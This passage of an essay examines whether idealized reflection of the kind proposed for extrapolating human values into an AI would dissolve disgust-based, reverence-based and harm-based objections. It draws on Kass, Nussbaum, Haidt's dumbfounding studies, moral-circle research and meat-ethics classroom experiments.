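A realist can say that at least one Miriam has made a mistake. If there is a fact about whether the siblings are doing wrong, then good enough reflection should find it from any starting point, just as two surveyors on opposite banks should agree on the width of a river. Continued disagreement would mean that somebody had stopped too early or used a bad method. This reply would secure a single correct verdict but leave open whether it favours the couple, since there are realists on both sides. It also wouldn't guarantee that people wanted what the verdict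 required, since someone like Caligula might learn that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel.

A more modest reply is that all reasonable procedures would give people true beliefs and correct mistakes in reasoning that they would recognize once somebody pointed them out. Carlsmith also expects some agreement among a person's possible idealized selves. For example, few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats. The result is therefore predictable when an objection depends on a factual error, such as the belief that the siblings would have sick children, and that may cover a lot of objections. But the same fact can push people in opposite directions if they care about different things. Learning more about the animals' pain would strengthen both a kind person's objection and Caligula's enthusiasm. Miriam's two verdicts would also remain, because neither depends on a false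 belief.

People could also choose a procedure on grounds they accept now, rather than look for the one correct procedure. Almost anyone would agree to sleep properly before making an important decision. A cautious person could start with changes like that, let each improved self approve the next change, and give a copy of her present self a veto. Miriam could try both orders and act only on the conclusions that both produced. Even without a single right answer, a person would have a reason to accept the result, because she authorized the process that led to it.

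Recent critics of CEV and similar theories have posed a dilemma that limits the authority of any such process. If the procedure includes moral improvements, such as becoming kinder, it assumes some of the answers it was meant to provide. If it includes only non-moral improvements, such as more facts and more sleep, someone still has to explain why a person *ought* to follow the result. Defenders answer that people already have values and can reason about what those values imply. But this reasoning gives consistency a special status. Most people want their moral views to be consistent, but they also want nobody to torture their families, and few would choose consistency if the two ever conflicted. People could still adopt an idealizing procedure as a practical way to instruct a powerful AI, without claiming that those who disliked the outcome were mistaken.

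They would also have to agree on the procedure. Forethought suspects that many people would find their idealized selves undesirably alien, or would accept only a kind of reflection that couldn't question their religion or ideology. The believer might agree to a thousand years of study only if nothing in it could make her doubt that the text is holy. Someone with no firm opinion about the burning has little to lose from open-ended reflection, but the believer could lose what matters most to her. Gloor observes that deferring to reflection is a commitment to treating values as something to discover. If the AI respected her condition, her objection would almost certainly survive. If it used a more open procedure, she could fairly complain that the designers' ideas about reflection had overruled her own.

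## Whether disgust survives reflection

One outsider regards his revulsion at the sibling couple as a form of moral perception. If he is right, his revulsion should survive reflection, and he may do well to trust it over his own arguments. Even if he is wrong, he might still condemn the couple after he stopped feeling disgusted, because his objection may have another basis. Philosophers have debated whether disgust deserves trust, and psychologists have tested how strongly it is related to condemnation.

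### Kass and Nussbaum

In 1997, after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass wrote "The Wisdom of Repugnance" to urge a ban on human cloning. In crucial cases, he claimed, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He asked whether anyone can fully justify the horror people feel at father-daughter incest, sex with animals, eating human flesh, or murder (passage reproduced in Econlib 2009). He thought that being unable to justify the horror didn't make it suspect. He placed the burden of argument on those who dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

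Kass has a point about certainty, since most people are surer that murder is wrong than they are of any theory about why. Feelings can also be a better guide than the reasoning that opposes them. *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who can find only reasons to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but helps him anyway out of compassion. More reasoning from the same premises might have led Huck to turn Jim in.

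But Huck felt compassion, and disgust may be a worse guide. In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, Nussbaum (2004) points out that nearly all of Kass's examples have victims. A murdered man hasn't consented, a young daughter can't consent to incest, and sex with animals usually hurts them. We can see what is wrong in these cases without disgust, so they are poor evidence that disgust detects wrongs that reason misses.

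Nussbaum also thinks that Kass chose an easy case by using a father and daughter. She says that sex between an adult brother and sister typically does not inspire disgust, and mentions the lovers in Wagner's *Die Walküre*, who are drawn to each other because they are siblings. This is surprising, since most of the adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed thought a brother and sister should be stopped or punished just for kissing, though that is not a measure of disgust. If Nussbaum is right, many of the couple's critics must be objecting for some other reason, and ridding them of disgust would do little to change their objections.

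Her main argument against Kass is a dilemma. Many people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples, and at disabled people who appear in public. Kass can either say that this disgust was wise, which is monstrous, or accept that some disgust misleads, and then he needs a way to tell which disgust to trust. McConnell and Kennett add that Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons in 1912 that the behaviour of militant suffragettes was close to nauseating. They also note that Kass himself objects to people licking ice cream in public.

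Kass later conceded part of this. Answering students' questions in ISI's *Leon Kass*, he says that repugnance may sometimes mislead, so he tries to give reasons for trusting it in particular cases, and that not everything that repels people passes this test. He compares repugnance to pain, which is a sign that something in the body needs attention. This view is more plausible, and it gives repugnance a smaller role. Pain is a good reason to see a doctor, but people also feel pain in limbs they have lost. On this account, the man who recoils from the siblings should look for something wrong with their relationship, and he might find nothing. But Kass also tells the students, "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder," so he would probably still worry about what the man would become if he stopped recoiling.

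### Magical thinking

Nussbaum bases her own account on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one, people sniffed two vials with the same smell of decay. Those who thought it was cheese usually liked it, and those who thought it was faeces found it repellent. Other participants refused to eat soup from a sterile bedpan or fudge shaped like dog faeces. After a dead cockroach was dropped in a glass of juice, people kept refusing that kind of juice.

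Rozin explains these reactions by two principles of what anthropologists call sympathetic magic: things that have touched continue to affect each other, and things that look alike share their properties. Nussbaum concludes that disgust correlates poorly with danger. She also claims that it expresses a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies, but this is more speculative than the experimental findings.

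She thinks this wish has done great harm. In Reason's *Discussing Disgust*, she describes how a dominant group brands others as smelly or slimy to distance itself further from its own animal nature. Her examples include antisemitism, misogyny and the Hindu caste hierarchy. In Colorado, supporters of Amendment 2, a measure against legal protections for gay people, circulated pamphlets saying that gay men ate faeces and drank human blood.

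A thoughtful objector who learned all this would have good reason to be suspicious of her disgust. She might reply that people also misdirect their anger and pity, and nobody proposes to discard those. Nussbaum answers that anger at a wrong, which she calls indignation, involves claims that other people can check, such as whether the harm happened, who did it, and how much it matters. But someone who is disgusted by bats can only describe the wet mouth and the ratlike body to a person who isn't, and hope that he comes to feel it.

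The experiments also count against the prediction that knowing more would remove disgust. People refuse the soup although they know that the bedpan is sterile. If disgust is as insensitive to information as Nussbaum thinks, an outsider could learn everything about the siblings and find them as revolting as before. Brandt's vivid exposure to the facts might or might not weaken the feeling. In CEV, the condition that people be "more the people we wished we were" would probably matter more, because the result would then depend on whether the outsider wants to have the reaction at all.

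Disgust also differs from indignation in what it makes people want. Nussbaum says that when she is angry at American politicians she wants to protest, but when they disgust her she daydreams about moving to Finland. A person who wants only to get away from the sibling couple already lives thousands of miles from them. If she still wants an AI to separate the couple, she must want something besides distance. She may want to see them punished, or she may feel that they contaminate a group she belongs to and can't leave, such as humankind. The second motive is still disgust, and it is dangerous because she can escape the contamination only by removing the people who cause it.

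Nussbaum doesn't think people should try to get rid of disgust altogether. It keeps them away from many real dangers, and she suspects that nobody could live comfortably with constant reminders of death. She also accepts that a foul smell can harm the neighbours. But she objects to using disgust as a test of what to forbid when nobody has been exposed to anything and the disgust comes from imagining what others do out of sight. The disgusted critics of all three remote communities are in that position.

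### Limited defences of disgust

Several philosophers think Nussbaum goes too far. Alexandra Plakias argues in *The Good and the Gross* that moral disgust tracks social contamination much as physical disgust tracks physical contamination. Some bad behaviour spreads from person to person, and disgust may protect people from catching it. She warns that the usual arguments against disgust, if they worked, would also cast doubt on many other moral judgments.

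Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, doubts that disgust extends so directly from poisons and germs to their social counterparts. He thinks disgust can still be evidence of wrongdoing, but as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. In later work, Plakias (2018) describes disgust as a response to wrongness that stops people from imitating those who break norms. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that disgust is fitting when directed at wrongs like cheating and exploitation, which pollute relationships by destroying trust.

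These defences make sense for disgust at a swindler in one's own town, but they give little support to disgust at the sibling couple. The siblings have deceived nobody, and hardly anyone outside their community will meet them, let alone copy them. If disgust is a response to wrongness, as Plakias suggests, then the judgment that the siblings are doing wrong needs some basis other than disgust. Disgust alone doesn't show that anyone has done wrong, since a baby's dirty nappy is disgusting too.

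The heuristic view is stronger, because a shortcut can be useful even when the person using it can't explain it. But people need shortcuts when they are short of time or information, and idealized reflection supplies both. An outsider with a thousand years to think about the siblings could check whatever her disgust seemed to indicate. Disgust would still be useful to her only if it drew on experience that no amount of study could recover, which is close to what Kass believed.

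### Condemning without a reason

The best-known evidence that people condemn first and look for reasons afterwards comes from a study that used a case very like that of the siblings. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy wrote up the study in 2000 but never formally published it. An interviewer told each of about 30 University of Virginia students several stories, then argued against whatever the student said. In one story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, are travelling in France during their summer holiday from college. They decide it would be interesting to make love. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

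Most of the students condemned them. When a student mentioned deformed babies, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and when a student mentioned emotional damage, he pointed out that there had been none. Some students ran out of reasons and still insisted that the act was wrong. Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding. The students were much better at giving reasons for their judgments of a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife.

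Haidt took such results as evidence that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, which people usually defend with reasons afterward. If he is right, the man who worries that the siblings might have sick children would, when corrected, just find another worry.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in 2015, in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They asked participants whether they believed that the siblings' night together had been harmless, and many did not. A reader who knows something about families may doubt an experimenter's assurance that nobody got hurt, and that doubt is a good reason to disapprove. Once Royzman and his colleagues also allowed for people who appealed to a general rule against such acts, very few participants still counted as dumbfounded.

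Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people can agree with a reason they are offered without having based their judgment on it. In studies published in 2020, they found that many participants either couldn't state the reason themselves or didn't apply it elsewhere. For instance, someone might accept that the siblings were wrong because they risked hurting each other, but see nothing wrong with sports in which people risk hurting each other.

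That is a good reply to the claim that dumbfounding hardly exists, but inconsistency has more than one explanation. A person may have a real reason and state it too broadly. She might think the siblings risked a relationship neither could replace, but say only that they "could get hurt", which is also true of boxers. She could also reasonably condemn a reckless act that happened to turn out well. Neither objection applies easily to a couple who have lived together contentedly for many years.

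Idealized reflection would separate the two groups in a way that no experiment can, because a psychologist can only tell participants that nobody was harmed, whereas CEV is supposed to model people who know it. The sceptical participants whom Royzman describes might then have no objection left. The participants who couldn't use their own reasons consistently are harder to predict. Some might be embarrassed that they had made up reasons, and others might agree with Kass that they didn't need reasons.

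### Arguments, pauses and reappraisal

In an experiment published in 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the story of Julie and Mark to test whether argument could change minds. Some participants read a weak argument in the siblings' defence, roughly that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that people probably evolved to find incest disgusting because inbreeding causes birth defects, and that since Julie and Mark used contraception, the disgust was no reason to condemn them. Some participants answered immediately, while others had to think for two minutes first.

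When people had to wait before answering, those who read the strong argument found the siblings' behaviour more acceptable than those who read the weak one. The quality of the argument made little difference among people who answered immediately. This suggests that people can reason about a disgusting case if they have a good argument and some time, and CEV would provide plenty of both.

One experiment with a single story and a two-minute pause can't support much, though. Many participants may still have condemned the siblings even though the average rating was higher, and the ratings don't show whether anyone felt differently a week later. The participants also read arguments on only one side. A clever defender of Kass could have written a strong argument for trusting disgust, and some participants might have found the siblings less acceptable after thinking about it for two minutes.

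Matthew Feinberg and colleagues tried to change disgust more directly through reappraisal, in which a person deliberately thinks about something in a way that makes her reaction less intense, as a medical student might learn to see a corpse as a lesson in anatomy. They reported in 2014 that American liberals reappraised their disgust more than conservatives did. Where liberals condemned a disgusting act less harshly than conservatives, part of the difference was associated with their greater use of reappraisal. The researchers then told some participants to reappraise their reactions to a video of two men kissing. Afterwards, conservatives given this instruction expressed more support for same-sex marriage than other conservatives, and about as much as the liberals did.

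This is the most encouraging result for anyone who expects reflection to dissolve purity-based objections. People became more accepting by handling their feelings differently, without hearing any argument. But reappraisal changes more than a feeling. A man who tries to watch the video calmly may notice that the two men are fond of each other, and that thought alone could make him more accepting. An effect on attitudes minutes after a video is also weak evidence of a settled change of mind.

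### Whether disgust makes people condemn

Researchers can isolate the feeling more cleanly by causing disgust with something unrelated to the act people are judging. McConnell and Kennett describe two famous experiments of this kind. In one, people at a filthy desk judged the characters in short stories more harshly than people at a clean desk did. In the other, researchers hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, and those people judged a character more harshly when the word appeared in the story. Over a dozen published experiments seemed to show the same effect, and for some years many philosophers treated it as established.

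In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers had induced unrelated disgust before or during moral judgments. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. Studies with positive results also seemed more likely to have been published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, essentially zero.

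Smells and tastes had seemed to work better than other methods of inducing disgust, so a taste experiment was a fair one to repeat. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and two colleagues reported that people who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly than people who drank water or something sweet. Their study had fewer than 60 participants. In 2020, a group of laboratories published a joint attempt to repeat it with more than 1,100 participants in 11 samples, and found no reliable effect.

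These results greatly affect what we should expect reflection to do. If disgust is a main cause of condemnation, a reflective person who disowned her disgust at the siblings would probably stop condemning them, just as the man who campaigns against green shoes gives up when he discovers his bitterness. If disgust has little influence, she could lose all of it and still condemn them as before.

The feeling may even come from the judgment. Someone who objects to sibling incest for some other reason might feel sick at the idea because he thinks it's wrong. Or he might call it "disgusting" without feeling sick, since people often use the word when they mean they are angry. Nussbaum suspects that English speakers do this partly because "outrageous" sounds prissy. A study that asks people how disgusted they are by a swindler may therefore be measuring disapproval rather than disgust.

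The bitter-drink experiments differ from the sibling case, however, because the drink produces disgust that has nothing to do with the story. The man who recoils from the couple is disgusted by them, and he may treat his disgust as information about them, which nobody does with a bad taste in the mouth. So the drink's failure to change people's judgments doesn't show that his disgust has no effect on his. Feinberg's experiment is closer to his case, but it can't separate the effect of feelings from the effect of thoughts. Removing disgust would probably end some objections to the couple and leave many others, but nobody has measured the proportions.

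The answer is easier to guess for the animal fights, since an objection based on pity for the animals doesn't depend on disgust. Without her revulsion at the blood, the objector could bear to look, and might even see the animals' situation more clearly.

### What worship can do for a text

The believer probably objects to the burning of the text mainly because people have destroyed something holy, rather than because it disgusts her. She may well feel sick when she hears of it, but her reverence would remain even if she were calmer by temperament and didn't feel sick. Whether reflection would weaken an objection based on reverence depends on what makes the text matter.

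The philosopher Harman (2006), in *Sacred mountains and beloved fetuses*, asks whether people can give a thing moral status by loving or worshipping it. Something has moral status if people can owe consideration to it for its own sake, as they can to a child but not to a car. She imagines a tribe that worships a mountain and believes that hiking on it does it terrible harm. Some hikers know this but climb it anyway, because it is slightly more enjoyable than other mountains nearby. Harman thinks that they plainly had a reason to stay away, even if the tribe never finds out. One possible explanation is that the tribe's worship has given the mountain moral status.

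Harman rejects the explanation because of another case. Nina is pregnant after two kinds of contraception failed, and on her way into an abortion clinic she passes protesters who sincerely love her fetus and will mourn it. Harman assumes that a fetus that isn't yet conscious has no moral status of its own. If worship could give status to a mountain, the protesters' love should give it to the fetus, since they feel as strongly as the worshippers do. Harman finds that unacceptable and sees no principled way to treat the two cases differently, so she concludes that love and worship never confer moral status. She admits that her assumption about fetuses is controversial, but even those who reject it have to explain why strangers' feelings should affect what Nina owes the fetus.

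In Harman's view, the hikers should stay off the mountain for the sake of the tribe. Things can be bad for people who never hear of them, as when a husband has an affair that his wife never discovers. But she doesn't think every disappointed wish is bad for the person who has it. Sally, a married woman, becomes fascinated by a young man at her local video shop. She never speaks to him, and she wants him to be alone for the rest of his life if she can't have him. If he falls happily in love, that isn't bad for Sally, unless she hears about it and gets upset.

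Harman explains why Sally's nosy preference doesn't count by giving other people something like a veto. A person's projects can make events in strangers' lives good or bad for her. But if a project concerns a central part of a stranger's life, and he rejects it or would reject it if he knew about it, its success or failure doesn't affect how well her life goes. There are exceptions where morality settles which attitude the stranger should take. A defender of apartheid can't veto the projects of people who campaign against it, and a slave brainwashed by his masters into accepting slavery can't make its survival good for the people who work to preserve it.

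Harman doesn't discuss burning a text, but her rule applies to it fairly clearly. A hiker's choice of mountain is a minor part of his life, so he has no veto. The yearly rite is presumably central to the lives of the people who perform it, and they would reject the believer's wish to protect copies they made themselves. On Harman's account, the burning isn't bad for the believer, although hearing about it may be. The verdict would change if someone in the community burned a copy to light his stove when he had other paper. The sibling couple have an even stronger veto, because few things are more central to a life than whom one lives with.

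Reflecting on this argument would change some people's minds more than others'. Harman mentions a non-believer who knocks a Jewish sacred text onto the floor and, out of respect for those who revere it, kisses it before putting it back on the shelf. An outsider like him might at first want the burning stopped too. If he accepted Harman's argument, he would realize that he had been concerned for the believers all along, and that the burning doesn't damage their lives in the way he had supposed.

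The believer herself has less reason to be moved by Harman's argument, which concerns what worship adds to a thing that doesn't already matter. She believes the text is holy independently of her worship, and she worships it for that reason. She could also claim one of the exceptions and say that the people who burn the text ought to welcome her efforts to save it. But that depends on whether she is right about the text, which is what they disagreed about to begin with.

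### The part that says "Yuck"

Yudkowsky imagines a critic who thinks that other people are "rotten bastards" and sees no reason why extrapolation would improve them. He notices that such critics tend to imagine something awful that people might want, then say "Yuck". He replies that extrapolated volition passes through the part of a person that says "Yuck", rather than the part that imagined the awful outcome. The standard behind the critic's disgust exists in human minds, and extrapolation is meant to find it.

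This is reassuring to someone who fears that CEV would choose a world full of cruelty. It is less reassuring for the siblings, since many people say "Yuck" about them. Yudkowsky uses the word for any rejection of an imagined outcome, so it covers pity for the fighting animals as well as nausea at the siblings. Nussbaum would want the AI to treat these two reactions very differently. Yudkowsky lets the people whom the AI extrapolates decide which of their reactions they want to count.

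He doesn't want everyone's present reactions to be final, though. He mentions the disgust that people of 1800 would feel at the America of 2000 when considering whether the programmers should inspect the outcome before they let the AI proceed. They might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the future the AI had worked out and answer only yes or no. But he thinks something in any good future is guaranteed to horrify us, *because* things will get better. A judge from 1800 might have seen a mixed-race couple and rejected the whole future because of it.

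The example is a good argument against giving present disgust a veto, but it is weaker evidence that reflection removes disgust. Most people in 2000 who felt no revulsion at interracial marriage had been born into a later society that taught fewer people to feel it, and had not reasoned their way out of it. Given knowledge and time, an abolitionist of 1800 who remained himself might have come to share their view, or might have thought that they had lost something.

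Being calm is not always enough to overcome disgust. In 1959 the British judge Patrick Devlin proposed that the law could forbid a private vice if ordinary people, looking at it "calmly and dispassionately", found its mere presence an offence. He had homosexuality in mind, and plenty of people in 1959 could have considered it very calmly and still found it an offence, as he expected.

So the result depends a good deal on whether people would want to keep their capacity for disgust. Yudkowsky distinguishes what is human from what is *humane*, by which he means what humans wish they were. People who are ashamed of their revulsion would disown it, and people who value it as moral perception would keep it, but most people have probably never considered the matter. If asked without warning, they might think of rotten meat and say they were glad to be capable of disgust. They could continue to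 trust disgust about food but stop trusting it about people, which is roughly what Nussbaum recommends. To choose that, they would have to accept that disgust counts as a reason to condemn someone only when something else supports it, such as the existence of a victim, and Kass's more devoted readers would not accept this condition.

The conservatives in Feinberg's study could reappraise their disgust, since they did so when a researcher told them to. Perhaps they seldom did so otherwise because it had never occurred to them, or because they thought a decent person ought to feel disgust. If someone had explained to them afterwards how the instruction had affected their opinion of same-sex marriage, some might have been grateful, and others might have felt tampered with.

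## Whether moral concern widens, and which objections grow with it

An objector who pities the fighting animals believes they matter morally. Singer's case for widening concern implies that more people would agree with her if they thought harder. He defended that prediction mainly by argument, but psychologists have since measured how far people's concern extends and tested whether an ethics class can change what people think and do. Their work bears on whether thinking widens a person's moral circle, and whether people with wider circles object to more of what others do. The second doesn't follow from the first, since someone might come to care about animals, stop eating them, and not mind what anyone else eats.

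### Measuring a moral circle

Early studies asked people to mark who was inside their moral circle and who was outside it. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a graded scale that also records degrees of concern. Participants sort 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, animals, plants and murderers, into four zones. They earn three points for each entity in the innermost zone, which is for those whose welfare they feel personally obliged to protect. Each entity in the next two zones earns two points and one point respectively, and those outside the moral boundary earn none, so totals can range from 0 to 90. The 117 Americans in the first study averaged about 44.

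They gave family and friends almost all of the nine points available to each group of three entities. Members of outgroups got 4.5, highly sentient animals 3.9, plants 2.5 and villains 1.1. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* reports a similar order among Chinese participants, with family at the centre of moral concern and murderers outside it.

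Villains rank low in people's moral concern, so a wider circle might still leave out the people who run the fights. In the American data, people who cared more about highly sentient animals cared no more than others about villains. An outsider who came to care about the animals and to see the organizers as villains could become more willing to have an AI coerce the organizers.

In their second study, Crimston and colleagues found that people with wider moral circles gave more weight to care and less to loyalty, authority and purity. We would expect this if people objected more on behalf of victims and less on grounds of purity as their circles widened. But the link with purity was weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores, and the study compared different people at a single time, so it can't show what happens when one person's circle grows. Crimston and colleagues mention reasoning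 and the desire for consistency as possible causes of wide circles, but leave testing them to later research. The believer's reverence needn't come with a narrow circle, since the first study found no link between the size of people's circles and how religious they were.

Crimston and colleagues mostly tried to predict sacrifices, such as giving a kidney to a stranger or dying to save the world's chimpanzees from a dictator. Their last study came closer to measuring objections. They invited psychology students at an Australian university to write in support of Tommy, a captive chimpanzee whose lawyers wanted a court to recognize him as a legal person. Anyone who joined wanted the law to override what an owner did with his animal, a nosy preference on a victim's behalf. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of joining by 6%, so ten extra points raised them by about 80%.

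This is some evidence that people with wider circles object more to how others behave, but the study had 89 students and its result only just reached statistical significance. The students were also only invited to campaign for a cause with an obvious victim, so we can't tell from the study whether a wide circle makes people more censorious in general. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports that people who assign moral worth to more entities are more willing to endorse helping others regardless of familiarity or proximity. That fits Singer's view of remoteness, though helping distant strangers is different from condemning them.

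In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, which ran from immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans. In a separate task, participants clicked on one of 16 concentric rings to show how far their moral circle extended, and liberals clicked further out. Because the outer rings enclose the inner ones, a click near the edge can mean only that a person's concern reaches that far, so a heat map of the clicks does not establish that liberals care more about rocks than about their relatives.

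With a limit of 100 units, anyone who gave more to animals had to give less to people. When Waytz and colleagues let another group give as many units as they liked, liberals still gave a larger share to nonhumans, though the relationship was weaker. Liberals and conservatives didn't detectably differ in the total units they gave, and the researchers concluded that the two groups distribute a similar amount of concern differently. The finding about shares is more reliable than the one about totals, which ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. With numbers so far apart, a correlation could easily miss a real difference.

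Another result from the first version is more relevant to idealized reflection. Participants divided their units once as they do in daily life and once as they thought a person ideally should. The two divisions hardly differed. Most of these participants seem to have been content with their circles of concern, so becoming more like the people they wished they were would widen those circles little. But they may not have thought about it for long. Someone who has never seen inside a slaughterhouse may find, once she has, that she must do more to live up to her ideals.

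### Whether the circle has grown or moved

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that Singer's history of widening concern leaves out what people have stopped caring about. Gods once had claims on almost everyone. In a story from Herodotus, the god Pan stops a messenger to complain that the messenger's city neglects him, and the city makes amends. Snakes, once sacred in many places, are now treated as ordinary animals. The dead have lost even more. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and the college now says two prayers for him a year. People have burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them up for paint. Gwern asks whether the circle of concern has expanded or shifted.

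An obvious reply is that people stopped honouring Pan because they stopped believing in him. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis making the same point about witches. Lewis thought it no moral advance to stop executing witches when you don't think there are any, just as nobody would call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he believed his house had no mice. But Gwern thinks this reply makes the expanding circle true by definition, because people count it as progress whenever they include a new being and say that a being never existed whenever they drop one. Gwern adds that many people who still profess a religion give little more than lip service to its gods and sacred places.

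This dispute matters more for writing history than for predicting the results of reflection. A fully informed person would rightly leave Pan out of her circle of moral concern if he doesn't exist, and should resume sacrificing to him if he does. The dead are a harder case because everyone agrees that they existed and wanted things. Wykeham's wish made sense only if there is a purgatory, but a grandmother's wish that her family keep her house doesn't depend on such a belief. Her descendants may sell it without having learned anything that makes her wish unimportant. On reflection, some people might conclude that they had been right to stop caring about such wishes, while others might be ashamed of having stopped.

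Sacred objects are among the things that have lost protection, so the believer has reason to expect fewer people to share her objection in future. She can't tell from history whether the people who don't share it will have reflected well. Some will have rejected her religion after careful thought, and others will never have heard a good argument for it.

Studies of children also complicate the idea that better reasoning widens concern. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, point to recent research in which younger children had wider moral circles than older ones in several domains. Older children reason better, but they have also had more time to learn which animals their society eats and which people it looks down on. If they would disown those lessons on reflection, their concern might widen again. Adults can also narrow their circles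 for convenience. Crimston and colleagues mention an experiment in which meat-eaters attributed less moral value to a cow when they were about to eat beef, an influence that idealized reflection would at least remove.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence that moral teaching can change both opinions and behaviour comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, could watch a short video about it, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The others had equivalent materials and discussion on charitable giving. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected their opinions to change but not their purchases,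 at least not detectably, because philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more often than other professors but report eating meat about as often.

Singer and Cokelet were right. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

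In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the lesson with 730 students and showed half of them a video with footage from factory farms. Students again bought less meat, and the video made no detectable difference.

It is less clear that reasoning produced these changes. In the first study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Students read an article arguing only one side, and the researchers couldn't fully randomize the groups. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, though Singer and Cokelet thought reason might have played a larger part. The psychologist Nina Strohminger wondered whether another nudge could reverse the effect.

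The topic also limits what the studies can show about moral circles. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose factory-farmed meat partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that people should eat less of it, so good arguments should push students in one direction. If the arguments were more evenly balanced, the same teaching might push students in both directions or in neither.

A student who comes to think it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat has acquired an objection to what most people around her do. But her answer and the receipts for her own meals don't show whether she would ban factory farming or stop her roommate from ordering a burger. Giving up meat is a sacrifice for her, whereas making other people give it up could require very little of her, so we can't infer one wish from the other. If students who had taken such a class learned about the distant animal fights,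 more of them would probably disapprove. Nobody asked them whether they would want an AI to intervene.

### Which arguments gain ground

Changes in opinion over a few weeks may fade, so it helps to look at decades. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues used 44 years of American polling to study why opinion on gay rights had changed dramatically while opinion on abortion had barely moved. In 2019 they reported that positions gain support when arguments about harm and fairness favour them, and gain it faster when the advantage is larger. Support for these positions rose among both liberals and conservatives.

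Their explanation relies on a difference in what persuades the two groups. Liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. In *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, Eriksson and Strimling (2015) had used a mathematical model to show how such a difference could move a whole population towards positions that suit the group with fewer kinds of value.

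An invented town shows how this can happen. It has 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and half of each group want a law against sibling couples. Supporters of the law defend it with a purity argument, and opponents use a fairness argument. The fairness argument moves everyone, but the purity argument moves only conservatives. Each month, every resident hears one argument from a random resident and adopts its conclusion if that kind of argument moves her. In the first month, half of the 50 liberals who want the law hear the fairness argument and change sides, and no liberals change back. Conservatives change sides in both directions, so 50 of them still want the law. Now 75 of the 200 residents want it, so in the second month conservatives hear the fairness argument more often, and the number of them who want the law falls to about 38. Real people are much more stubborn, but a weak version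 of the same tendency could add up over decades.

Some direct evidence supports the assumption about persuasion. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Summarizing the findings in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling says that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative.

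Moral opinions change more slowly when both sides can appeal to harm or fairness. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* contrasts same-sex marriage, where opponents appeal to authority and purity, with euthanasia and bans on pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments. Strimling told Nautilus that the arguments have no effect unless people are discussing the question.

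The researchers didn't study the three practices, but their mechanism gives a rough prediction for each.

| Practice | Harm and fairness arguments against it | Harm and fairness arguments for leaving it alone | What should happen to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling couple | Relatives can exploit each other, and a breakup could split a family | Both are adults, both consent, and other couples may live together | They decline, perhaps slowly |
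| Animal fights | The animals suffer and didn't agree to fight | Many of the critics eat factory-farmed meat | They spread |
| Burning the text | The news hurts believers | The people who burn the copies made them and take nothing from anyone | They decline |

Whether the objection to burning a holy text spreads depends on how believers argue for it. Saying that the fire desecrates something holy will persuade few people who don't already think so, but saying that it humiliates a vulnerable minority may persuade many more. A believer who cares only about the text's holiness therefore has a reason to talk about harm, and her objection could spread among people who don't share her actual reason for it.

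The study is an uncertain guide to idealized reflection for two reasons. Polls often ask what the law should allow, so some people who changed their answers may still have objected to a practice they had decided to tolerate. More importantly, the mechanism works equally well whether liberals are right to disregard purity arguments or are missing something. Kass would say that they are missing something, and that public opinion drifts towards whatever the less perceptive group can understand. Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together" would include this kind of mutual persuasion in the extrapolation. The believer might ask the AI to leave it out, and a liberal would probably want it kept.

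### Why new objections may replace old ones

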